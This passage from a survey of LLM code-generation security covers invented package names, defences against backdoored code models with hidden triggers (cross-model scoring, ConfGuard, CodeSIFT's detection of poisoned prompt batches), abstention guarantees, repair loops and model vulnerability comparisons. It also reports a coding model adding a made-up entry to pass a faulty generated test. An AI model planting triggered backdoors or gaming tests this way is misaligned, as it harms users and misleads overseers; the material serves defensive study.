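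The questions came from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, in which commercial models from 2023 and 2024 invented 5.2% of packages on average and open models invented 21.7%. The newer commercial models have improved little on that average. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in Churilov's test, now does about as well as they do, but the test didn't include the smaller open models that many people run on their own computers.

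Churilov's corrections to his paper show how easily a registry check goes wrong. Earlier versions used fixed lists of package names from 2025 and reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. The largest error came from Python packages that programs import under a different name. For example, programs use `import yaml` to load the PyYAML package, so looking up `yaml` can make correct code look like a hallucination. The old lists also lacked packages that were already available when the models suggested them. Fixing these and some smaller errors lowered the rates by about a fifth.

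Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found another source of false alarms in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. Modules such as `os` and `math` come with Python and aren't in the registry. Counting them as invented raised the measured hallucination rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. The size of this error depends on how researchers collect the package names. Djire and colleagues asked models for lists of useful packages, while Churilov extracted names from complete answers and found no standard modules among his suspected hallucinations.

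Djire and colleagues tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which invented far more package names than those Churilov tested. Qwen2.5-1.5B invented 63% of the Rust packages it listed. Its average per prompt was lower, at 40%, because its longest lists contained the most inventions. Giving the models relevant registry entries before they answered reduced the average rate across all models and languages from 29.7% to 18.1%. For JavaScript, however, it made seven of the eight models worse, and the rate rose by an average of 12.7 percentage points.

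A model can also lower its rate by recommending fewer packages, so Djire and colleagues measured whether the recommended packages suited the task as well. By that standard, having the model always choose its most probable next token gave the best compromise on average.

A more basic weakness of a registry check is that it stops flagging a name as soon as someone registers it, which is when the danger begins. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 were in a registry about six months later. At least one had carried malware, and most of the others were ordinary published packages whose contents he didn't inspect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. A check for existence can't distinguish a malicious package from a useful one, so Churilov also searched OSV, a public database that records known malicious packages.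 That search can only find packages that somebody has already discovered to be malicious.

### Comparing a tampered model with others

A model that nobody has tampered with can produce scam addresses and invented packages. Someone can also deliberately train a model to insert malicious code. Such a model may behave normally unless a prompt contains a particular trigger, so ordinary testing can miss the malicious behavior.

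McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes having other models judge the code. Each of $n$ models writes a program for the same request. The score of program $c_i$ is calculated like generation uncertainty, but with probabilities from the models that didn't write the program:

$$\text{score}(c_i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} U_j(c_i)$$

Here $U_j(c_i)$ is the average negative log-probability that model $j$ assigns to the program's tokens. The user picks the program with the lowest score, assuming that untampered models would assign malicious code a low probability.

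McDanel only proposes this method and reports no experiments. He states that the malicious part must be large relative to the program to be detected, because the score is an average. Suppose that the other models give each token of a 1,000-token program a probability of 90%, except for five malicious tokens that get 1%. The score is 0.128, compared with 0.105 for a clean version. A harmless program in a slightly unusual style, with a probability of 87% for every token, would score 0.139 and look more suspicious than the malicious one.

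McDanel also assumes that the models are different enough in origin not to share the same hidden problem. That is reasonable if someone has tampered with just one of them, but much less so for bad material that many companies collected from the same public web. In the Scam2Prompt audit, all four models produced addresses from the same 2,029 malicious domains, and Churilov found 104 package names that all five of his models had invented. Other models might well rate code containing such addresses or package names as plausible.

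### Suspiciously steady confidence

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of tampering in the model's token probabilities. A model that has learned to produce a fixed piece of text in response to a trigger has usually seen that text many times in training, so it writes it with almost no uncertainty about each token. Normal answers also contain very predictable tokens, but they eventually reach a point where several continuations are plausible.

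ConfGuard stops an answer when more than ten consecutive tokens each have a probability above 99%. An uncertainty filter instead flags code that the model generated with low confidence, so it would pass a malicious command generated with near certainty.

Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions (SIQA and CommonsenseQA) and one set of chats (UltraChat). The table gives averages over five kinds of trigger. The malicious output was a shell command that downloads and runs a script.

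| Model | SIQA: caught / false alarms | UltraChat: caught / false alarms | CommonsenseQA: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |

A simpler detector, which flagged answers with unusual perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability), did much worse. For Llama on SIQA, it caught 89% of the malicious answers but also flagged 53% of the normal ones. ConfGuard raised the average time per answer only slightly, from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

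ConfGuard did worse than its average in some settings, and in one it flagged 27.6% of normal answers. Even a false-alarm rate of 5% would be a problem in practice, because malicious answers are presumably much rarer than in the test, where half the prompts contained a trigger. At that rate, if one answer in 1,000 were malicious and ConfGuard caught 99% of those, only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

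None of the tasks involved writing a program. Wang and colleagues also limited answers to 50 tokens. A program often has hundreds, which gives many more chances for a harmless run of predictable tokens. Such runs are common in code, for example in standard imports and the fixed phrases that Java requires. The false-alarm rate on generated code could therefore be much higher than in the table. The malicious outputs in the tests also had fixed wording, which made it easy to establish which answers were malicious.

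Labels are harder to get when the malicious code has no fixed wording. *RTLGuard* (2026) describes a defence for tampered models that write hardware designs. Malicious code in these designs can be valid and hard to spot. To measure success, the paper has another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, compare each design with its specification and label it clean or malicious. Any malicious design the judge misses makes the defence look more effective than it is, so the paper adds two more checks on the labels in its main experiment.

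### Testing a batch of prompts

The final method, CodeSIFT, tests a batch of prompts instead of a single program. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*. They call a prompt malicious if it leads a model to write code with a security weakness that a normal answer to the same task wouldn't have, even if the code neither contacts a scam site nor contains a backdoor.

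CodeSIFT uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's parameters would change if a particular example counted slightly more in training. For a prompt $z$, the model writes several responses $\hat z$, and the score is the average size of the change they would cause:

$$\text{IF}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat z}\Big[\varepsilon\,\big\|H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\hat z)\big\|\Big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\hat z)$ measures how the model's error on the response depends on each parameter $\theta$. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training error curves around the current parameters, and multiplying by its inverse accounts for what the model has already learned. The constant $\varepsilon$ is the small extra weight given to the response. A response that fits poorly with the rest of the model's training should get a high score. $H$ is far too large to compute for a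 model with billions of parameters, so Quinzan and colleagues approximate it using 100 samples of public code.

Welch's t-test then checks whether the average score of the batch is higher than that of a reference set of harmless prompts. If malicious prompts score $\delta$ higher on average than harmless ones and make up a share $q$ of the batch, they raise the batch average by $q\delta$. With one malicious prompt in ten, the difference to detect is a tenth as large as in a fully malicious batch.

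Quinzan and colleagues wrote 400 malicious and 400 harmless prompts in Python and tested three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Half the malicious prompts concerned logins, permissions and sessions, and the other half infrastructure and cloud services. For the login prompts, the AUROC was between about 0.6 and 0.85 at the lowest share of malicious prompts tested, and close to 1 when they made up 40% to 50% of the batch. For the infrastructure prompts, the AUROC peaked between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the model. When a batch contained no malicious prompts, the test's false alarm rate was close to the chosen significance level.

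Static analysers were less reliable at the same task. Bandit did almost as well as CodeSIFT for DeepSeek-Coder but was near chance for the other two models, and Semgrep often did worse than chance.

An AUROC of 0.98 here means that a contaminated batch almost always ranks above a clean one. It doesn't mean that CodeSIFT can find the malicious prompt, which Quinzan and colleagues leave to future work. A company with access to the model's parameters could use the result to decide which batches of requests to examine more closely.

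CodeSIFT may also be detecting unusual code rather than malicious intent. The malicious prompts include specialised topics such as container escapes and cache poisoning, while many of the harmless ones ask for routine work such as parsing data or reading files. The error $\mathcal{L}$ is a sum over tokens, so differences in response length could also affect the score. A test using harmless prompts on equally specialised topics, with responses of similar length, would be more convincing. The method also assumes that insecure code is unusual for the model. That is doubtful for ordinary requests, because models often write the same insecure code in every sample.

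## Deciding what to accept, reject or repair

A detector produces a flag, a score or a list of suspicious lines, and a team must then decide what to do with the program. The team can accept it, discard it and generate another, ask a model to repair it, or have a person read it. How much unsafe code remains depends on both the detector and this decision.

### What a filter lets through

Rahman and colleagues compared five ways of flagging programs at the same false-alarm rate, using 3,506 working programs from six models. They set the rate at 12% because the static analysers wrongly flagged that share of secure programs. The table applies their results to an imaginary batch of 1,000 working programs, of which 300 are insecure, a plausible share for an open-weight model.

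| Detector | Share of insecure programs flagged | Insecure programs flagged | Insecure among accepted | Residual unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysers | 18% | 54 | 246 of 862 | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 21% | 63 | 237 of 853 | 27.8% |
| Yes/no verdict, 32B model | 27% | 81 | 219 of 835 | 26.2% |
| Audit pressure, 32B auditor | 32% | 96 | 204 of 820 | 24.9% |
| Audit pressure with analysers | 37% | 111 | 189 of 805 | 23.5% |

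Without a filter, 300 of 1,000 accepted programs would be insecure, or 30%. Each detector wrongly flags 84 of the 700 secure programs. Filtering by audit pressure, which measures how unlikely a reviewing model is to copy the code, rejects 96 insecure programs along with 84 secure ones and lowers the insecure share to 24.9%. To reach 5% with the same number of false alarms, a detector would have to catch 89% of the insecure programs.

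Even the analysers' 18% probably overstates how useful they are in practice. A finding counted only if it matched the weakness the task was designed to test. A developer doesn't know which weakness to look for and would see all the findings, including many irrelevant ones.

The judge's result is surprising because GPT-5.6 Sol was the best method for locating flaws. With a false-alarm limit of 5% of harmless statements, it found 82% of the vulnerable ones, compared with 53% for audit pressure. But that test used only insecure programs, so it didn't measure how often the judge names lines in secure ones. A list of lines is also harder to adjust to a chosen false-alarm rate than a score.

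The filter would be even less useful for a model that writes safer code. Suppose only 60 of the 1,000 programs were insecure, about the share for Claude Opus 5, and audit pressure had the same detection and false-alarm rates. The residual unsafe rate would fall from 6% to 4.7%, and only about one flag in seven would be correct. Generating a replacement for a rejected program often wouldn't help either, because models tend to repeat the same flaw in every sample.

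### Why one cut-off doesn't suit every task

A filter needs a cut-off score, and a cut-off that works for one task can fail completely for another. Suppose secure programs score about 1 and insecure ones about 2 on one task, while on another they score about 4 and 5. Within each task, the scores separate the programs perfectly. But a cut-off of 3 would accept every program for the first task and reject every program for the second.

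Such shifts occur in practice. For CWE-347, in which a program fails to check a digital signature properly, Rahman and colleagues found a cross-task AUROC of 0.18 for audit pressure and 0.09 for the yes/no verdict. The insecure programs mostly scored lower than the secure ones, so a filter would have rejected mainly secure code.

A team could set a separate cut-off for each kind of task, but it would need programs of that kind with known security results. To set a cut-off for a single task, the team would already need security tests for that task, and it could run those tests instead.

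### Abstaining with a statistical guarantee

Some researchers let the model decline to answer and choose the cut-off so that they can guarantee a maximum error rate among the answers it does give. Jeong, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, built a system of this kind. It returns a program if the program's score is at least $\tau$ and otherwise returns "I don't know". The quantity it controls is the false discovery rate (FDR):

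$$\text{FDR} = P(\text{the program is wrong} \mid \text{the system returns a program})$$

This is the residual unsafe rate with "wrong" in place of "unsafe". To choose $\tau$, the method uses a calibration set of problems for which it can check the model's programs. For each possible cut-off, it counts the wrong programs among those it would accept and calculates an upper confidence limit on the true error rate. It then picks the lowest cut-off whose limit is within the target $\varepsilon$, so that it answers as many problems as possible. The guarantee is

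$$P(\text{FDR} \le \varepsilon) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of drawing a misleading calibration set.

For example, suppose that a fixed cut-off accepts 50 calibration programs and all are correct. If the true error rate were 4.5%, a run of 50 correct programs would happen 10% of the time, because $0.955^{50} \approx 0.10$. We can therefore be 90% confident that the error rate is at most 4.5%. Showing that it is at most 1% with the same confidence would take about 230 accepted programs, all correct. The full method needs somewhat more data because it tries several cut-offs and allows for mistakes in the labels.

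Jeong and colleagues get the labels by fuzzing. They run a reference solution and the model's program on many automatically varied inputs and check whether the outputs match. By default, a program counts as correct if it passes at least 65% of these tests in expectation, and the target error rate is 30% with $\delta = 0.1$. This guarantees, with 90% confidence, that at most 30% of the returned programs fall below the 65% mark, which is a weak standard for code that someone intends to use.

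On APPS, a collection of programming problems, the method reduced GPT-4o's error rate from 43% to 22%, but it answered only 34% of the problems. On HumanEval, it reduced the rate from 21% to 5% but answered only 16%. The results also depend heavily on the score, which by default is the average log-probability of the tokens. When the method used the model's stated confidence instead, it failed to keep the error rate within the target.

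Conformal methods also use a calibration set to turn a score into a decision with a known error rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies a related technique to parts of a program. Its system, RisCoSet, deletes the parts the model was least certain about and guarantees that, for a chosen share of tasks, the remaining partial program could be completed into a correct one.

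Deleting nearly everything satisfies this guarantee, so the method's usefulness depends on how much code is left. In one experiment on the MBPP benchmark, 88.5% of the partial programs could be completed correctly, but RisCoSet had removed 72% of the program's structure on average. With a looser guarantee, it removed only 3%, but the share of partial programs that could be completed correctly fell to 66.5%. Deleting uncertain code would also tend to leave vulnerabilities in place, because models often write the vulnerable line with high confidence.

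None of these guarantees covers security. Jeong et al. and Xu et al. both define correctness by results on ordinary tests, which an insecure program, such as a password hasher without a salt, can pass. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) argues that generating and running tests is essential for deciding when a code model should abstain. To cover security, those tests would have to include attacks.

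The mathematics would work with security labels too, but there is a limit on what any cut-off can achieve. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives it from simple arithmetic. Let $\mu$ be the share of all outputs that are wrong, $\alpha$ the target share among accepted outputs, and $p$ the share accepted. At most $\alpha p$ of the outputs can be both accepted and wrong, and at most $1-p$ can be both rejected and wrong. It follows that

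$$\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If 30% of programs are insecure and the target is 5% among those accepted, even a perfect detector has to reject at least 26% of all programs. Audit pressure rejects 180 of the 1,000 programs to reach a residual rate of 24.9%, whereas a perfect detector would reject 68 to reach the same rate.

All the guarantees also assume that future tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. Kotte tested what happens when they don't, though on question answering and name extraction rather than on code. Cut-offs calibrated on one dataset and used on another missed a 10% error target in 14 of 16 cases. The models were wrong on at least 40% of the new data, so meeting the target would have required rejecting at least a third of the answers. A monitor that received the correct answer every time,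 even after abstaining, met the target in all 16 cases. The equivalent for generated code would be to run security tests on every program, including the rejected ones.

A team that moves from short functions to a web application, or changes its model, therefore can't assume that an old guarantee still holds.

### Running the functional tests first

The simplest decision rule is to reject any program that fails its functional tests and check only the rest for security. Siddiq and colleagues call this execution gating and found that it reduced overconfidence more than the other measures they tried. It needs no retraining or extra model calls, but it discarded a large share of the programs in their study.

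Gating cannot stop a working but insecure program. Based on the reported rates, about 61% of the GPT-4o-mini programs that passed the gate were insecure, as were about 69% of those from Gemini-2.0-Flash and 56% of those from Qwen3-Coder-Next. The gate mainly saves people from reviewing code that nobody would use. Siddiq and colleagues recommend using the model's confidence only to decide what people should review first, because it is too unreliable for approving code.

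### Repair guided by the model's confidence

Repair could in principle save a program that a filter would discard. In the same study, Siddiq and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence could guide repair. They adjusted the confidence figures on half of the 100 SALLM tasks and tested the repairs on the other half, which had 6,000 programs per model. The adjustment combined the model's confidence with counts of 16 risky patterns, such as calls to `eval`.

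The loop flagged a program if its adjusted confidence was below 0.5. The model then received the task, its own code and an instruction to fix any vulnerabilities while preserving the functionality. The model had up to three attempts, and the loop stopped early if the confidence reached 0.5. Finally, the researchers reran the functional and security tests.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
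|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that worked, before and after | 29.5% → 12.4% | 59.0% → 54.7% | 15.4% → 6.6% |
| Programs that worked and were secure | 6.9% → 3.7% | 15.5% → 15.5% | 5.8% → 2.4% |
| Flagged programs made secure | 1.0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Working programs broken by repair | 69% | 7% | 70% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the loop reduced the number of programs that both worked and were secure from about 413 to 224. The secure share of its working programs rose from 23% to 30%, but this increase is misleading because many programs stopped working.

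The loop never fixed a flaw that required replacing a dangerous function. Python's `pickle`, for example, can run code hidden in the data it loads. The usual fix is to switch to a format such as JSON that can't contain code. The models instead kept the original call and added superficial checks around it. The instruction to preserve functionality may have encouraged this.

Siddiq and colleagues therefore tried a prompt that explicitly allowed the model to replace the dangerous function, even if this changed the data format. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini removed 35% of these vulnerabilities and Gemini removed 42%. But only 4.6% of GPT-4o-mini's repaired programs were both secure and working, and none of Gemini's were. When the prompt included examples of insecure code and its secure replacement, all three models removed 61% to 65% of the vulnerabilities, but at most 3.3% of the programs were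 both secure and working.

According to the paper, the removal rate is the better measure of the security gain because some programs failed for trivial reasons, such as a missing line break at the end of the output. Some failures were trivial, but broken programs are also harder to attack. At most 7% of the programs repaired with examples passed the functional tests, so it is unclear how many of the removed vulnerabilities were really fixed.

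Siddiq and colleagues conclude that the filter identified risky programs correctly and that the bottleneck was the models' inability to repair them. The evidence for the filter is weak, since 93% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were broken or insecure before repair, so programs flagged at random would nearly always have been risky. The loop could also replace a working program with a broken one. This was avoidable, but the loop used the model's confidence to decide when to stop and used the tests only to measure the result.

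### Repair guided by tests

SecGent, which Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, describe, writes its own tests and uses them to decide which repairs to keep. It works as follows:

1. A model rewrites 944 entries from MITRE's CWE catalogue in the language of programmers. This happens once, before any task arrives.
2. For each task, a model imagines an insecure solution. SecGent uses this description to search the catalogue and picks the five most relevant weaknesses.
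3. A testing model writes one functional and one security test, each of which can make several checks. It does this before any code exists, so it can't adapt the tests to a particular solution.
4. A coding model receives the task and the five weaknesses, but not the tests, and writes the program.
5. SecGent runs the tests. If one fails, the coding model sees the error and proposes a repair, up to twice.

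Let $f(y)$ be 1 if program $y$ passes the functional test and 0 otherwise, and let $s(y)$ be the same for the security test. A repair $y'$ replaces $y$ only if

$$f(y') \ge f(y), \qquad s(y') \ge s(y), \qquad f(y') + s(y') > f(y) + s(y)$$

In other words, neither result may get worse and at least one must improve.

In CWEval's redirect task, for example, a function should accept only addresses that belong to `example.com`. Gemma-4-26B's first version correctly rejected `example.com.attacker.com` but also rejected the legitimate address `music.example.com`, because it compared only the text after the last dot with the whole domain. The functional test exposed the mistake, and the repaired version compared the full ending of the host name. It still passed the security test, so SecGent kept the repair.

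Al Mamun and Uddin ran SecGent on all 119 CWEval tasks, five times each, and judged the results with the benchmark's own tests. They compared it with four alternatives. Direct prompting gives the model only the task. Retrieval adds a general instruction to write secure code and five CWE descriptions found with an ordinary search. CodeGuarder supplies examples of vulnerable and repaired code, and AutoGen has a second model review each program. The table shows the share of single attempts that produced working, secure code.

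| Method | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 49.9% | 53.6% | 48.6% | 54.6% | 81.2% |
| Retrieval | 67.6% | 70.1% | 52.9% | 57.1% | 86.6% |
| CodeGuarder | 53.1% | 59.3% | 43.0% | 52.1% | 69.6% |
| AutoGen | 64.2% | 62.5% | 53.3% | 56.5% | 87.9% |
| SecGent | 77.1% | 79.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% | 92.1% |

CodeGuarder made Claude Sonnet 5.5 worse, mainly because more of the programs it wrote stopped working. Security advice often has this effect. In another task, Qwen3-Coder-30B with retrieval correctly blocked line breaks in a web header, but its check was too strict and also rejected an ordinary list of languages.

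The share of working programs that are insecure is more informative for anyone deciding whether to accept working code. These figures are calculated from the paper's results.

| | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 30% | 28% | 31% | 29% | 4.1% |
| SecGent | 4% | 7% | 16% | 14% | 0.8% |

With SecGent, about 47 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 595 programs still failed. About 43 of those didn't work, and four worked but were insecure, compared with 21 under direct prompting. The open models started with about the same share of insecure programs as the imaginary batch of 1,000, and SecGent reduced that share far more than any of the filters would.

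However, CWEval suits SecGent unusually well. Each task is built around one CWE, and SecGent's search included that CWE, or a more specific version of it, among its five choices in 89% of tasks. A function in an ordinary project may have no weakness to find, or its weakness may depend on code elsewhere.

### How much the repairs contributed

Most of SecGent's improvement over direct prompting came before the repair step. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.2% with direct prompting, 89.4% with SecGent without repair, and 92.1% with repair. Gemma-4-26B scored 49.9%, 72.3% and 77.1% under the same three conditions. Telling a model which weaknesses to consider before it writes the code evidently helps more than fixing the code afterwards.

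The repairs that helped mostly fixed ordinary bugs. SecGent kept 291 repairs across the five models. According to CWEval's tests, 71 of these turned a failing program into one that worked and was secure, and 66 of those 71 programs hadn't worked before. Only ten repairs made a program secure without also fixing its functionality.

Eleven repairs damaged programs that had been both working and secure, usually because the generated tests were wrong. One task asked for a directory's contents, but the functional test also required the directory's own name in the list, so the coding model added a made-up entry to pass. A security test for another task required ten bytes of content from a five-byte buffer, which favors programs with the kind of memory error the test should catch. SecGent's rule for keeping repairs can't prevent such cases because it compares programs only on the generated tests.

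Still, 11 losses against 71 gains is a much better balance than in the confidence-guided loop. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the rule for keeping repairs may not explain all of the difference. SecGent's coding model also received a specific error message, which is more useful than a general instruction to fix vulnerabilities.

The generated tests would be a poor basis for rejecting programs. For Gemma-4-26B, 270 of the 595 initial programs failed at least one generated test or didn't build, but only about 165 failed CWEval's tests. At least 105 of the 270 were therefore working and secure by CWEval's standard. SecGent limits the harm from these false alarms by keeping the original program unless a repair does better on the generated tests, and it accepted only 45 repairs for this model. If a program still fails the generated tests after two repair attempts, SecGent returns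 it anyway, and the developer has to decide whether to use it.

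## Comparing unsafe rates across models, languages and coding agents

How much unsafe code gets past a filter depends heavily on how much of it the model writes. Published rates range from 6% to about three quarters of working programs. The choice of tasks and the way researchers count failures can change the rate as much as the choice of model.

### Thirty-two models over successive releases

In October 2026, de Moura and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of successive models so far. It covers seven families: the proprietary models of OpenAI and Google, and the open-weight models of Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. They tested three successive flagship releases from each family, plus smaller "compact" versions where available. The 32 models date from February 2024 to August 2026. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of the 119 CWEval tasks, 380,800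 in total, from prompts that didn't mention security.

With one attempt per task, the functionality-security gap is the share of all programs that work but are insecure. For the newest flagships, it ranged from 0.13 (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 0.28 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). With 50 attempts, the gap is the share of tasks for which a model writes at least one working program but no secure one. The table shows how much the gap changed from each family's first flagship to its newest.

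| Family | Change with one attempt | Change with 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.175 | −0.148 |
| DeepSeek | −0.094 | −0.160 |
| MiniMax | −0.056 | −0.085 |
| Qwen | −0.050 | −0.033 (not significant) |
| Z.ai | −0.046 | −0.077 |
| Moonshot | −0.037 | not significant |
| Google | −0.027 (not significant) | −0.107 |

De Moura and colleagues conclude that every family narrowed the gap but none closed it. The evidence is strong for OpenAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax, which each have a p-value of 0.001 or less for at least one of the two changes. It is weak for Moonshot, whose only significant improvement has a p-value of 0.015. The study ran 28 tests of this kind, so one or two would probably look significant even if no family had changed.

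Progress was also uneven. GPT-5 had a gap of about 0.10, slightly narrower than that of its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With 50 attempts, the gaps for Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot widened at the middle release and then narrowed. Some of the overall improvement may come from memorised tasks, since CWEval was public when companies trained most of these models. But memorisation can't explain why newer models got worse on some weaknesses.

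The gap between the share of programs that work and the share that are also secure understates Google's progress. Between the first and newest Gemini flagship, the share that worked rose from 69% to 94%. Based on the published gaps, the share that worked and were secure rose from about 38% to 66%. The gap barely changed, but the insecure share of working programs fell from about 44% to 30%, a substantial gain for a developer who runs functional tests and discards programs that fail.

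### Flagship and compact models

Many developers choose compact models because they cost less to run. De Moura and colleagues compared 11 compact models with their flagships, once with one attempt per task and once with 50. In 13 of the 22 comparisons, the gaps did not differ significantly. In eight of the other nine, the compact model had the wider gap.

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the exception, with a gap of about 0.23 compared with 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's compact GPT-5.6 Luna had a gap of about 0.19, compared with 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna was also less secure than the older GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 CWEs with the highest failure rates, so developers who upgraded from GPT-5 mini to Luna probably got less secure code.

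Functional tests may not reveal that one model's code is less secure than another's. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote almost as much working code as V4 Pro, but less of it was secure. Z.ai's GLM 4.7 Flash wrote fewer working programs than the company's flagship, but the gap between its working programs and those that were also secure was nearly the same, so a larger share of its working programs must have been insecure. De Moura and colleagues describe GLM 4.7 Flash as weaker overall without being less secure in particular, which is true of the gap but not of this share.

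### Flaws that persist and flaws that return

Nearly every model still wrote code with two weaknesses, log injection (CWE-117) and HTTP response splitting (CWE-113). In log injection, a program writes a user's text into a log without removing line breaks. The Python programs typically used something like `f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"`. If `msg` contains a line break followed by text that looks like a log entry, the log will show an event that never happened. HTTP response splitting is the same mistake in a web header. The programs checked the header's type but didn't remove line breaks from its value before inserting it.

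In both cases, one extra step that removes the line breaks fixes the flaw. More than half of GPT-5's working programs for CWE-113 were secure, so current models can do this task. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower share of secure programs than GPT-5, though it kept some of the improvement.

Progress on other weaknesses varied by model family. OpenAI's flagships stopped making the mistake behind cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which a user's text reaches a web page unescaped and can run there as a script. DeepSeek's, MiniMax's and Google's models made it much less often, Qwen's made it as often as before, and Moonshot's made it more often. For path traversal (CWE-22), in which a program reaches files outside the intended directory, only two of the newest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, left fewer than half of their working programs insecure. All the families improved on server-side request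 forgery (CWE-918), in which a user makes the server contact an address it shouldn't.

Some newer models also reintroduced old flaws:

- For CWE-400, the uncontrolled use of computing time, the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek were worse than earlier ones. The task is to search a text. Earlier models looked for the exact words, while the newest treat the user's search term as a regular expression, a pattern language in which some patterns take an enormous time to match.
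- OpenAI's newest models read past the end of a block of memory (CWE-125), which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never did in their working programs.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of integer overflow (CWE-190) among the newest models, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none. It also went back to running user input as code (CWE-95).
- The newest DeepSeek models loaded untrusted data unsafely (CWE-502) in almost every working program for that weakness.

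The regular-expression case suggests that this can happen when a more capable model writes a more general solution, which gives an attacker more to exploit. Several CWEs have only one or two tasks, though, so these results describe particular tasks better than whole types of weakness. De Moura and colleagues read samples of the code to check that the regressions followed a consistent pattern.

### Differences between languages

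C had the highest insecure share of working programs in 27 of the 32 models. It still had the highest rate when de Moura and colleagues counted only the 15 CWEs that have tasks in all five languages. The flaws were mostly in how programs handled text and file paths. CWEval's separate C tasks for memory safety had the lowest rate of all, so memory errors don't explain the result. In Python or Go, one library call makes a user's text safe for a web page, but in C the model has to write that function itself. Many C programs appended the username unescaped, with `strcat(message, username)`. Every working C program that Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote for cross-site scripting was insecure, although Google's Flash models had almost eliminated the flaw in Python and Go.

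Libraries explain several other differences. For CWE-347, in which a program doesn't properly check a digital signature, 73% of working Go programs were insecure, but only 4% of Python programs were. The Python library decodes a signed token only after the programmer names the permitted algorithm, so nearly every Python program named one, while the Go programs accepted several.

For unsafe loading of data (CWE-502), 80% of the Python programs were insecure, compared with none of the JavaScript programs. The Python prompt imports an unsafe loader from the PyYAML library, and most programs used it. About one in five called `yaml.safe_load` instead, and all of those were secure. JavaScript's loader is safe by default. The 80% rate therefore depends partly on the import that the benchmark's designers put in the prompt.

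Developers can take advantage of the same tendency by including safe functions in the code they show a model. Library maintainers can go further by making the safe option the default, which protects even people who never think about the weakness.

### An earlier study with a bleaker conclusion

Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, had used the same benchmark to test four releases each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. The models each wrote ten programs per task, for a combined total of 14,280. With ten attempts, the final gap was 10 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 17.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.2 for Llama 4 Scout. The paper describes the proprietary models' improvement as marginal and the open-weight models as stagnant.

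"Marginal" is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results. It refers to a reduction of about 0.05 from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, the first of three steps. Over the whole sequence, the reduction was 0.216 for GPT and 0.129 for Claude. De Moura and colleagues report that the paper's GPT gap on a single attempt fell from 0.360 to 0.144, much like the fall from 0.30 to 0.13 in their own study. The two studies' GPT data agree quite well, even though their conclusions sound different.

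The studies disagree about open-weight models. Cannavale and colleagues tested only Llama, and ended with Scout partly because they lacked the computing power for a larger Llama 4 model. In the newer study, all five open-weight families narrowed their gap, and with 50 attempts DeepSeek narrowed its gap about as much as OpenAI did. Among the newest flagships, the narrowest and widest gaps are both in proprietary models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap of 0.28 is close to Llama 4 Scout's 0.296. The earlier conclusion therefore applies to Llama rather than to open-weight models in general.

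Both studies found near-total failure to prevent log injection and HTTP response splitting. Every working program that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for these two weaknesses was insecure. De Moura and colleagues, who did not test Claude, call them a blind spot shared by the whole field. The newest Claude models may no longer have this blind spot. In the SecGent experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5, without any help, wrote only 21 working but insecure programs out of 595 on the same 119 tasks. The two weaknesses have tasks in all five languages, so they must account for at least 50 of the 595 programs. Unless most of those 50 didn't work, the model wrote many of them securely.

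Cannavale and colleagues also found the regression on out-of-bounds reads, which appeared in none of GPT-4 Turbo's working programs and all of GPT-5.2's. Most of the rates in their breakdown by weakness are close to zero or 100%, as expected when each rate is based on only a few tasks. A single change in how a model writes code, such as more elaborate pointer arithmetic in C, can move its rate from one extreme to the other.

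### Open models, frontier models and agents

Rahman and colleagues report the insecure share of working programs for each generator in their study of audit pressure:

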